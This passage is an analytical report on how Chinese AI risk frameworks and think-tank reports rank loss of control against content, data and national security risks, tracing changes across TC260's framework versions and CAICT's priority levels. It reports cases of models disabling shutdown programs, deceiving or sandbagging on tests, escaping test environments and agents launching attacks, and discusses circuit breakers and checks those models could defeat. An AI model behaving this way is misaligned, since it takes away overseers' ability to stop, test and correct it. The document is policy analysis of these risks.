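# How Chinese AI risk reports rank loss of control against content, data and national security risks

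## The reports, the vocabulary and what counts as a ranking

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, gave "medium-low" priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries one step higher, at "medium", according to AI Safety in China, an English-language newsletter from the research group Concordia AI.

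Chinese think tanks, universities and expert committees publish many reports that list the risks of AI, such as forbidden political content, stolen data and loss of control. They sometimes also say which risks the government or industry should tackle first. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. One possible cause is misalignment, where the system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Both are frontier risks, the severe risks of the most capable models, which also include help with weapons and cyberattacks. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, says in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

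### Who writes the reports

CAICT answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and has a central role in national AI standards, safety tests and companies' safety commitments. It writes mainly for firms. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a governance report published in January, sets out safety practices for companies that develop, deploy or apply AI, and thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, a bank and two telecoms operators for their help. (In English, its title differs from that of the November 2025 report only by the word "governance", so the two are easy to confuse.) The political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the January report's four authors come from CAICT, an AI industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. They write that attention worldwide has moved from broad risks to those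 that hold back industrial use. With that outlook, they are likely to favour risks that a company can act on now.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 brought together specialist bodies, research institutes and companies for its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version of its catalogue of risks and remedies. The framework includes guidance for everyone from model developers to ordinary users. It carries more official weight than a scholar's essay, though experts close to the regulator do not always speak for the leadership. For example, in November 2025 an expert programme at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC also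 organises, presented a report that warned of AI risks to human survival, but AI Safety in China observed that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI.

Universities have more freedom but are still tied to the state. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as a main channel for policy ideas into the Communist Party. University presidents are generally party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national aims. Tsinghua University in Beijing has the strongest connections. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which holds long-running talks with American think tanks. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, the State Council, leads a second Tsinghua institute, which makes recommendations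 on domestic AI rules. The two institutes' readers therefore include Chinese officials and foreign counterparts. Tsinghua is also the hub of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes CAICT and has represented China in international discussions of AI safety since February 2025.

Reports from the same university can also emphasise different concerns. One report from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai covers cooperation with developing countries and unequal access to AI, while another from the same centre covers ethics and the risks of superintelligence. A researcher who read only one would get a very different impression of Fudan's concerns depending on which they chose.

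National security institutes serve the state's intelligence, defence and foreign policy arms, and they tend to treat AI as a factor in rivalry between powers. AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 an expert at a leading institute warned that humans could lose control over AI and that great powers could misjudge each other because of technology. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

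Concordia AI, based in Beijing and Singapore, is independent of the ministries and writes for both foreign and Chinese readers. Besides the newsletter, it runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and it launched the second version in July 2026 (AI Safety in China, 2026). Because Concordia specializes in frontier risk, it is the quickest to pick up what a Chinese report says about it. Ding read half of CAICT's November 2025 report, and in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* he instead covered tests of coding models, attacks that use cleverly worded prompts, and sensitive material in a model's reasoning. He did not mention the priority scheme. Both accounts of the report are fair, so anyone who relies on English summaries should read more than one.

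### What the terms cover

The word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from hostile acts or political threats). TC260 translates it as "safety" in the title of its framework, but as the "security" in "cybersecurity" in its own name. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, CAICT gave the new name in English because the old and new names would look the same in Chinese. Ding handles the ambiguity by writing "safety/security" throughout.

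Translation hides how much the scope of 安全 varies. The Chinese edition of the International AI Safety Report (*国际人工智能安全报告*, 2025), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, has the word in its title, but a Chinese ministry's report on "AI 安全" may cover much more. It can treat false answers, a hacked server and a threat to the state as parts of the same subject. Chinese and foreign lists therefore differ partly because they were meant to cover different risks, regardless of how those risks are ranked.

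Content security (内容安全) means keeping AI output within Chinese law and official values, and above all keeping out politically forbidden material. Singer and colleagues describe it as protecting the information environment that the party manages. The term can also cover the reasoning that some models write out before they reply. CAICT and Ant Group tested one such model, DeepSeek's R1, and found sensitive categories in 6% of its reasoning processes. ChinAI reports that CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk".

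Data security (数据安全) is the protection of training data, personal data and state data against leaks, theft, poisoning and unlawful use. One of CAICT's cases concerns Ollama, a tool organisations use to run DeepSeek's models on their own machines. By default, it left a network port open without checking who was connecting, so an outsider could extract sensitive assets or feed in false information. Data security overlaps with content security. CAICT also describes how prejudice, private details or hidden triggers in training data can lead a model to produce illegal output later, and an author could reasonably classify this under either heading.

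The AI divide (智能鸿沟) is the gap between countries or groups that have models, computing power and skills and those that do not. This harm can occur without a malfunction or an attack. Fudan University links it to export controls and technology alliances, which can narrow smaller countries' choices. This kind of risk competes with loss of control for diplomatic attention, but its remedies are training and local computing capacity, whereas loss of control calls for the means to supervise and stop a system.

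"Balancing development and security" (统筹发展和安全) is the official formula requiring growth and security to advance together. TC260 gives the two equal weight in its 2026 framework but also makes innovation the "first task" (第一要务). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated the claim of equal emphasis in September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The formula weighs precaution as a whole against growth, so it does not rank individual risks such as loss of control and data leaks against each other.

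### The meanings of 失控

The usual Chinese word for loss of control is 失控 (*shikong*). Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, examined it in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) and found no established definition of the word as applied to AI in Chinese literature. Authors generally define control and treat whatever falls short of it as 失控. Li separates two dimensions of the term, one in which the thing itself no longer runs according to set rules or human wishes, and another in which people lose their ability to operate and manage it.

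Li then includes both ideas in his definition, under which an AI system is out of control if it either fails to operate in line with human-intended objectives or cannot be effectively supervised and interrupted by people. This is broad enough to cover a navigation system that sends a van down the wrong road, even though the driver can switch it off. Li also borrows two tests from international law for when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires that the state finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations, while "effective control" requires direct orders for the particular acts. By analogy, a company might have overall control of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, without effective control of each thing the agent does.

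How much the choice of meaning matters is clear from three passages that Li quotes, two from TC260's 2025 framework and one from a white paper on AI agents:

| Passage | Contains the word 失控 | System departs from what people intended | People lose command of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons reaches terrorists | Yes | No | No |
| An agent leaves its set course, with unpredictable physical effects | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
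| AI gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for control | No | Yes | Yes |

Searching for the word finds two passages. Counting passages that fit either of Li's dimensions also gives two, but not the same two. Counting only cases in which people lose command of the system gives one, which the word search missed because TC260 wrote there of AI "escaping human control" (脱离人类控制). Anyone counting mentions of "loss of control" in Chinese reports therefore has to read each passage and state which meaning they are using. English versions do not solve the problem, because the translators used "loss of control" in the weapons passage as well.

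### Four ways to rank a risk

The most direct evidence of a ranking is a stated priority, where an author compares at least two risks and says which comes first. CAICT did this by weighing severity, likelihood and technical maturity. Strong language alone is not enough. The Straits Times reports that Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", which shows concern at the top but not which risks he would rank lower. A stated priority also depends on the question being asked. CAICT considered loss of control very severe but unlikely in the near term, so its "medium-low" rating is a judgement about how soon to act, and it still asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The rating is also one institution's view at one date.

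A risk's position in a list and the space it gets are much weaker evidence of its rank. Authors order lists for many reasons. TC260 starts with inherent risks, which lie in the technology itself, then covers application risks, which arise in its use, and finally derivative risks, which affect society more widely. That order follows the path from the model to the public, so later risks are not necessarily less harmful. Sometimes the last item is presented as the most serious, as when CAICT's January 2026 report lists misjudgment by models, failed value alignment and "even" (甚至) technical loss of control.

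The length of a discussion can also suggest a different ranking from its position. In the same report, CAICT discusses three dangers of increasingly capable models. It starts with false answers, then covers errors from combining text, images and sound, and ends with behaviour that people cannot control. The third discussion is longer than the other two together, and most of it describes experiments from abroad in which models resisted shutdown or deceived their testers. The extra length may reflect worry or just a good supply of striking foreign examples, so it is unclear whether CAICT ranks this danger high or low. Position and length become useful evidence when they change between versions of one document, or when a stated priority supports the same ranking.

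Tests are better evidence of practical effort than the priorities stated in a preface, because they take money and staff time. A body that tests mostly for forbidden content has put its resources there. But it is hard to find all of a body's tests. The first version of CAICT's safety benchmark, from April 2024, included items on power-seeking and hostility to humanity, while a May 2025 update reported only on false answers. Ding at first concluded that the scope had shrunk. He later withdrew this in ChinAI after finding that he had missed CAICT's detailed assessments of 15 coding models. Testers are also limited to what they know how to measure, and invented facts are far easier to score than power-seeking.

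A binding duty is the strongest sign that the state will make somebody bear the cost of reducing a risk. According to Singer and colleagues, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out assessments that focus mainly on politically sensitive content. In May 2026 three state bodies, including the CAC, named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents and told developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour. The Standard reports that a mandatory national standard for agents is being prepared.

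The absence of a duty is harder to interpret. Officials may leave a risk out of the rules because they consider it remote, or because they do not yet know what to require. An inspector can test a chatbot today with a list of forbidden questions, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a far more capable model would resist being switched off. One duty can also address several risks. Being able to halt an agent within seconds helps protect a developer against a software fault, a hijacking by hackers and a system that resists its operators, so the rule alone does not show which of these the regulator had in mind.

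## Order of risks in China's national AI safety framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version lists risks, then technical remedies, then wider governance measures. The biggest change is in how the framework treats AI that acts against human wishes. In 2024 TC260 listed uncontrollable AI last of 26 risks and described it as a future danger. In 2026 models that break rules, deceive testers and refuse instructions came fourth, among the faults of present-day systems.

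All three versions are guidance. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared version 3.0 to a measuring stick in a state television interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Companies do not have to follow version 3.0, but regulators can measure them against it.

### Version 1.0: two classes and 26 risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides risks into two main classes, inherent risks and application risks, with 13 in each. Six of the inherent risks come from models and algorithms, four from data, and three from the surrounding software, computing equipment and supply chain. Five of the application risks arise in cyberspace and three in the real world. Two more are "cognitive", meaning that they affect what people believe, and three are "ethical".

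Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes three classes of risk in version 1.0, the third being derivative risks such as job losses, the electricity use of data centres and students' loss of creativity. The official English text of 1.0 has no such class and does not mention electricity or students' creativity, though version 2.0 mentions both. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a project that places a European standards expert in China, also describes two classes in 1.0 and a third added a year later. Geopolitechs probably attributed material from the 2025 version to the 2024 one.

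In 2024, TC260 filed loss of control under the ethics of using AI. In a one-sentence entry, it warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from people. One of the two entries above it covers discrimination and the AI divide, and the other covers challenges to the traditional social order, including changing views on employment, fertility and education.

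A table at the end of the document matches each risk to its remedies. TC260 did not yet have a remedy designed for uncontrollable AI. It listed one technical measure, which it also prescribed for challenges to the social order: systems used in government, critical infrastructure and fields that affect public safety should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls could stop a faulty system at a power company, but would do little about a model that had copied itself to a computer somewhere else.

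The phrase "loss of control" occurs only once in the English text, in an entry on finance, energy, transport and similar services, where it refers to systems that fail because of improper use or an outside attack. A search for the phrase would therefore miss the text's coverage of AI takeover. TC260 also used "alignment" narrowly. In a guideline on biased models and the quality of training data, it asked developers for alignment algorithms to keep "value and ethical risks" controllable.

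Content is much more prominent than loss of control. It is the first application risk, and its entry includes threats to national and ideological security, false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. Harmful content also appears under training data and under cognitive warfare, which is the use of false or extremist material to interfere in another country's affairs and shape what its people think. The framework lists four inherent data risks: unlawful collection, harmful or poisoned training material, poor labelling and leaks. A fifth data risk, listed among the application risks, concerns officials and employees who type internal information into an AI service.

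The supply chain comes last among the inherent risks. TC260 wrote that "certain countries" might use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. Version 1.0 has no separate class for national security, but the topic appears in several entries, including those on content and on weapons. The general principles at the start also include safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests.

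At the time, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #17* credited the framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". Three of the 26 entries, on cyberattacks, weapons and uncontrollable AI, are clearly about frontier risks. But "substantial" is too strong for loss of control alone, which gets one sentence and one borrowed remedy.

### Version 2.0: a third class and a grading system

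Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 kept the inherent and application classes and added a class of derivative risks after them. China Daily quotes passages from the new class on falling demand for traditional labour and on the electricity, land and water consumed by disorderly construction of computing facilities. The derivative class now also includes escape from human control.

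TC260 also made the scenario more specific, with AI that might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power, The Straits Times reports. It added a fifth governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", to the original four. An expert commentary later published on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

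An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first among its principles. It calls for human control at critical stages, so that people make the final decisions. The corresponding measures for extreme situations are "circuit breakers", which cut the system off when something goes badly wrong, and "one-click control", which lets an operator stop it with a single command. Both address loss of control much more directly than the emergency controls of 2024 did. But they work only if the AI system cannot disable them, and that assumption came into question a year later.

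#### A misuse risk under the name of loss of control

The weapons passage in 2.0 is the one most likely to mislead a reader, because it uses "loss of control" to describe misuse by people. TC260 wrote of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists and extremists could obtain this knowledge through an AI system that can search for documents and use them in its answers. The system does what these users ask, and the harmful aims are theirs.

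Version 1.0 already contained this danger, under the plainer name of misuse of dual-use items (goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses). In 2024 TC260 proposed keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, and it repeated this in almost the same words in 2025. The danger also needs a different remedy from that of a model evading a shutdown, because removing the data would not prevent the evasion, and a circuit breaker would not help once a terrorist had copied down the instructions.

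Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, saw the attention to extreme risks as one of version 2.0's most important updates. His commentary gave both weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour as examples. Grouping them makes sense when considering how bad the outcome could be, but a measure of concern about misalignment would need to exclude the weapons passage.

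#### How the grading works

Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks by three factors:

- the level of intelligence of the AI system;
- the nature of the application, or what people use the system for;
- the scale of the application, or how widely they use it.

A model might answer customers' questions for one shop. If a hospital group used the same model to help decide on treatment, the nature and scale of the application would change, and the grade should rise even though the model was identical. A more capable model in the same hospitals would raise the grade again.

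OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary on version 3.0, describes a five-level scale and says each industry is to work out its own detailed rules. It lists the scale as a 2026 addition, though the grading system itself dates from 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading system into a formal standard. Sheehan and Singer found the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" at that stage.

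The grade applies to a particular system in a particular use. A hospital regulator can use it to decide which AI tools to inspect first, but it does not show whether TC260 considers forbidden content worse than loss of control. CAICT compared risks directly when it gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority, whereas the three factors include no such comparison.

#### Content first, according to Carnegie

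Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, see growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0, but they still expect politically sensitive content to come first. They argue that controlling such content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs have been secondary.

The follow-up to version 1.0 fits their view. In January 2025 TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to implement the framework. The standards finished by October included ones for labelling AI-generated content. These deal with what AI produces and how people recognise it, and they were ready well before any equivalent for circuit breakers. Labels are not purely a tool of political control, since they serve several purposes, including protection against fraud.

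Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic, even though TC260 released official English translations of both versions and version 2.0 (2025) presents the framework as a way to build agreement among governments. TC260 released version 2.0 at China's own cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting the following week, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. If they are right, the passages on loss of control were written partly as instructions for Chinese officials and companies.

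### Version 3.0: a fault in present models

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the bodies that helped draft it. Version 3.0 keeps the three classes but lists more risks, including 17 inherent risks, up from 13 in 2024. The application class now opens with four risks from AI agents and four from embodied AI, meaning robots, vehicles and other machines that AI controls. Three cybersecurity risks come next, and the social and political risks that follow bring the total to more than thirty.

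| Risk | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI acting against human wishes | 26th and last, as a future ethical risk | 4th, as a fault in models; returns under cybersecurity and derivative risks |
| Forbidden or harmful content | First application risk | Below agents, embodied AI and cyberattacks |
| Data | Four inherent risks | Seven inherent risks |
| Cyberattacks | One entry, fourth among application risks | A separate group, third in the application class |
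| Supply chain | Last inherent risk | Last inherent risk |

The fourth entry in 3.0 is headed "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期). TC260 warns that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security protections. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

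A box beside the entry gives cases from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown program and kept working after a user ordered them to stop. Others recognised that they were being tested, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done. Another model exploited weaknesses in its test environment to get a better score, broke out and entered real systems outside. TC260 names no company, but the last case resembles the July 2026 intrusion at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which The Straits Times attributes to escaped OpenAI agents. The newspaper also reports a similar problem with a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got past the barriers of a British government test environment in August.

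TC260's earlier entry described self-aware machines that might one day compete with people for power. The new entry requires no self-awareness or leap in intelligence, only a model that pursues its task by means its developers did not intend. The entry moved from 26th place to fourth because TC260's list runs from the technology outwards to society, and the committee now sees the behaviour as a fault in models themselves. The new position means that developers have to treat it as a technical problem of their own, not that TC260 considers it the fourth most serious risk.

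#### Where misalignment appears

Two other entries come close to misalignment as researchers use the term. The second risk on the whole list is unreliable safety mechanisms. TC260 says one cause is insufficient "safety alignment" during training, which means the model never properly learns its safety rules. Under cybersecurity, TC260 describes an agent that oversteps its limits while doing a legitimate task, forms the intention to attack another system and carries out the attack by itself. The agent attacks as a way to complete its task, although nobody has hacked it or asked it to do harm.

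The entries on agents are more mixed. TC260 groups misunderstood intentions, departures from the planned path and hijacked goals together, and says they may result from design limits, a changing environment or malicious interference. A developer would need different defences for each. Retraining may help an agent that misreads its instructions, but if an outsider has taken over the agent's goals, the developer first needs to shut the outsider out.

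TC260 still lists escape from human control as a possible derivative risk. In the preface, it also raises a newer worry, that AI is beginning to improve itself and could develop at a speed and in a direction that people can neither foresee nor control. It says this "needs attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕), which is mild language compared with its detailed account of agents. Application risks fill about six pages of the Chinese text, while derivative risks get about two pages that also cover society, the environment, culture and ethics.

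In its 2024 principles, TC260 promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By version 3.0 it had added risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), and it now proposes work on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. Under the principle on preventing loss of control, TC260 gives only one example of a "prominent" risk: agents whose behaviour goes out of control. This is the closest the framework comes to stating a priority, although TC260 does not say which risks are less prominent.

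#### Content, data and national security in the new order

Content has moved down the application class because TC260 put agents, robots and cyberattacks ahead of it. The class still covers content risks, and OhmyNews lists cognitive warfare, illegal information that threatens ideological security, and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like. Illegal output also appears in the first few pages, among the inherent risks. TC260 describes it there as a possible result of unsuitable training data and as the aim of attackers who use hidden instructions to get past a model's safeguards.

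Data has gained the most entries in the inherent class. TC260 now includes training data of unknown origin, false statements about individuals, and synthetic (AI-generated) training data. If developers mix too much poor synthetic data into the training set, errors can build up from one model to the next. With seven data risks and four model risks, data would outrank loss of control by number of entries, but that number mostly reflects how finely TC260 can divide a subject it knows well.

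The supply-chain entry has hardly changed since 2024. It is still last among the inherent risks and still attributes the risk to other countries' export controls, though it now also cites "technological monopoly". It fits oddly beside software faults, since a chip embargo is not a defect in a model. OhmyNews calls it the most noteworthy item in the document and thinks it shows a basic difference between the United States, which sees AI risk as technology escaping human control, and China, which sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society. This contrast is too sharp, because TC260 describes models escaping human control in some detail in the first part of 3.0. OhmyNews also accepts that the Chinese list includes all the catastrophic risks on the American one.

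National security concerns also appear in less obvious entries. TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders cannot check their safety rules and users cannot adjust them. It also criticises open models, because anyone may be able to remove their protections and a developer cannot fix every copy already in use. The leading American companies sell closed models and many Chinese companies release open ones, so the first criticism applies mainly to foreign firms, while Chinese developers have to address the second. OhmyNews found that the appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

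### What TC260 asks developers to do

央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on the launch, says companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal. In the report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of checking, in which a company assesses itself, an outside body verifies the result, and regulators recheck it and carry out spot inspections. The report also says the tests should change as the technology does.

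In the box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 itself warns that safety evaluations are of doubtful value when models behave differently under test. Three layers of checking do not help much if the model recognises all three as tests, so outside verification protects better against a careless or dishonest company than against a deceptive model.

The most detailed demands are in a new appendix on managing the risks of agents, which runs to about nine pages in Chinese, against two for the principles of trustworthy AI. OhmyNews summarises the main steps:

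- give each agent its own identity;
- allow it only the permissions that its task requires;
- have a person approve high-risk operations;
- when the agent is retired, withdraw its credentials and shut down any processes still running.

The Korean commentary compares this to managing an employee, from hiring and delegation to approval and departure. The steps would limit the damage from a misaligned agent, but also from a stolen password, and TC260 lists the abuse of identities and permissions first among agent risks.

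TC260 had already studied agents in a separate 90-page report. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in Concordia AI's newsletter, explains that the committee divided an agent's abilities into perception, planning, memory and action, and identified 11 security threats across them, with measures against each. Most are practical, near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also proposes limits on agents' behaviour and autonomy, and ways for people to intervene. Concordia sees "some concern about loss of human control" in those proposals. That reading is suitably cautious, since ordinary software faults are reason enough to want both.

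Officials who presented 3.0 to a domestic audience also stressed practical matters. According to 央广网, Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC's data and technology centre, said current compliance work needs better routine testing for poisoned training data, hidden access points in open-source components and weak safeguards. He said it also needs closer coordination where AI overlaps with data security and personal information. Wen, the law professor, said agents and robots have separate entries because actions in the virtual world now carry over into the physical one. Neither mentioned models that resist their operators, the part of 3.0 that looks most striking from abroad.

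### Official statements in 2026

Chinese leaders referred to loss of control several times in 2026, usually without saying what they meant. In June, Premier Li Qiang told the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian that humanity could lose control if governments were slow to regulate AI, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). He also mentioned disruption to jobs, security threats and ethical lapses. The OECD marks its summary as AI-generated, so his exact wording should not be given much weight. According to this summary, he was talking about governments falling behind the technology, which could happen even if every AI system obeyed its user.

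Xi Jinping used the word 失控 ("loss of control") at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. In a *Forum* discussion of the speech published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, one contributor considers this new. Chinese policy documents have long called for AI to be "controllable" (可控), but that can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The contributor thinks Xi's "loss of control" is "probably best understood as the risk of AI systems running afoul". This is much broader than misalignment, because a fault or an attack can make a system run afoul of its operators even if its goals don't differ from theirs.

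Xi's other remarks do not settle the matter. The Straits Times reports that he asked the authorities to watch both inherent and derivative risks. TC260 uses the same names for two of its three risk classes, and those two cover risks from invented facts to unemployment. Xi also spoke of integrating AI with the economy, and the DigiChina contributor describes firm human control as the party's precondition for that growth.

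The clearest statement came from Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, the CAC. On 1 September, Wang called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape isolated test environments, bypass safety limits and attack real production systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. TC260 described almost the same sequence in version 3.0 two weeks later. Wang's statement is much better evidence of concern about misalignment than either leader's speech because it was about how models behave.

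The Foreign Ministry was vaguer. The day after the release of 3.0, a reporter asked spokesperson Guo Jiakun about warnings from American AI researchers, some of whom fear human extinction. ETV Bharat reports that Guo called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". But he described China's own laws and policies as meant to prevent "abuse and misuse", which concern how people use AI.

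DigiChina's doubts are therefore well founded for Xi's speech, and the same caution suits Li's and Guo's remarks. The doubts are harder to maintain for Wang's statement and for version 3.0 of the framework, in which TC260 describes models that deceive testers and agents that turn a legitimate task into an attack. The technical bodies have been more precise than the leaders, and it would be a mistake to assume that the leaders meant the same specific risks.

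Carnegie's Sheehan and Singer ranked content first in October 2025, before version 3.0. They based their ranking on binding rules, so a new order of risks in a guidance document cannot overturn it. New legislation could, if it gave developers duties to keep control of their models that were as firm as their existing duties on content. Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, said at a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law. In October, AI Safety in China was reporting on draft AI laws written by experts.

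## Reports that score risks and set priorities

TC260's framework gives little guidance on which risks to tackle first. In November 2025, CAICT sorted AI risks into four levels of priority and put loss of control in the third. A group centred on Guangzhou University published a different kind of grading in 2026, using 523 real cases. The group left out loss of control, declining to judge it, so its result is less similar to CAICT's than it looks.

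### CAICT's four levels of priority

CAICT released its 58-page report on 24 November 2025, after long reports on the same subject in 2023 and 2024. According to AI Safety in China, the report prioritizes risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology.

| Priority | CAICT's grounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | High consequence and high likelihood, already present in current systems | None given |
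| Medium | Relatively low severity, high likelihood, mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high severity, low near-term likelihood, immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence |
| Low | Early technology or limited reach | Applications in new fields that are still at proof of concept |

CAICT named no risk that belongs at the top level, which makes that level the least informative. Chatbot data leaks rank ahead of loss of control, but readers cannot tell where forbidden content, cyberattacks or invented facts would go. In tests published with the report, CAICT rated two of 15 coding models as high-risk, but that grade describes the models and is separate from the priority levels. The report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia found the omission surprising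 because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks.

CAICT suggests that the lowest priority level could include technologies at proof of concept and risks that have not yet threatened the physical world. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have fitted both descriptions in November 2025. Its very high severity apparently raised it one level, but not above a data leak of relatively low severity.

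CAICT also rated loss of control together with self-awareness, which may have lowered its rating. The report divides frontier model risks into "alignment resistance" and self-awareness, and for self-awareness it cites a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language. That is weak evidence, because machines routinely exchange data in forms that people cannot read. A model can also resist its operators without being aware of itself. Concordia mentions no priority for alignment resistance, the category closer to misalignment in present models. The "medium-low" rating therefore applies to a distant form of loss of control and may not reflect CAICT's view of misalignment in general.

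Maturity is the most debatable of the three variables. CAICT treats a mature technology as a reason to act sooner, which makes sense for a think tank that writes for companies. A chatbot that a bank already uses needs protection now, and engineers know roughly what protection to install. But maturity overlaps with likelihood, since a technology that barely exists is unlikely to do harm soon. Loss of control is therefore marked down twice for much the same reason. There is also a case for acting early on an immature technology, while developers can still change its design. CAICT partly does this by asking for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

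### How the scoring rule can change the order

AI Safety in China gives no rule for combining the three variables, although the ranking of two risks can depend on the rule used. The example below multiplies scores from 1 to 5. The scores are illustrative, not CAICT's, but they follow its verbal descriptions of the two risks.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
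| Data leak | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Loss of control, likelihood up one point | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Loss of control, likelihood and maturity up one point | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 |

Multiplying the variables puts the data leak ahead of loss of control by 32 to 20, the same order as CAICT's. If the rule instead ranks risks by severity and uses the other variables only to break ties, loss of control ranks first, with a severity of 5 against 2, even though neither risk has changed.

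The product alone can also reverse the order if the likelihood and maturity scores for loss of control rise. With severity at 5, likelihood times maturity must exceed 6.4 for loss of control to pass 32. Both scores start at 2, giving 4. Adding a point to one gives 6, which is just short, while adding a point to both gives 9, well above the threshold. If only one score rises, it must rise by two points. If a more sceptical scorer started both scores at 1, they would have to rise by at least four points in total, for example to 3 each, before loss of control came first.

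Without maturity, loss of control would outrank the data leak on these scores, because severity multiplied by likelihood gives 10 for loss of control and 8 for the leak. With the sceptic's likelihood of 1 for loss of control, the leak would still rank higher, by 8 to 5.

A five-point scale also limits how much severity can count. Loss of control scores only two and a half times as high on severity as the leak, although it might kill large numbers of people while the leak might expose customer records. If the scale had no upper limit, any severity score above 8 would rank loss of control first, even with likelihood and maturity still at 2, so the choice of scale can determine the ranking before anyone scores a risk.

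Putting severity first would rank any imaginable catastrophe, however far-fetched, above every ordinary data leak, and a regulator with a limited budget might never get to the leaks. The Guangzhou group recommends assessing catastrophic risks separately, which is one way to avoid this problem.

### A risk map from 523 cases

The Guangzhou study appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which also funded part of the work through a project on national regulation of large models. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides risks by what triggers them. "Internal" risks, such as invented facts, come from the model without hostile interference. "Application" risks come from outsiders who attack or misuse it. Both Chinese terms contain 安全, which the English abstract translates as "safety" for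 internal risks and "security" for application risks.

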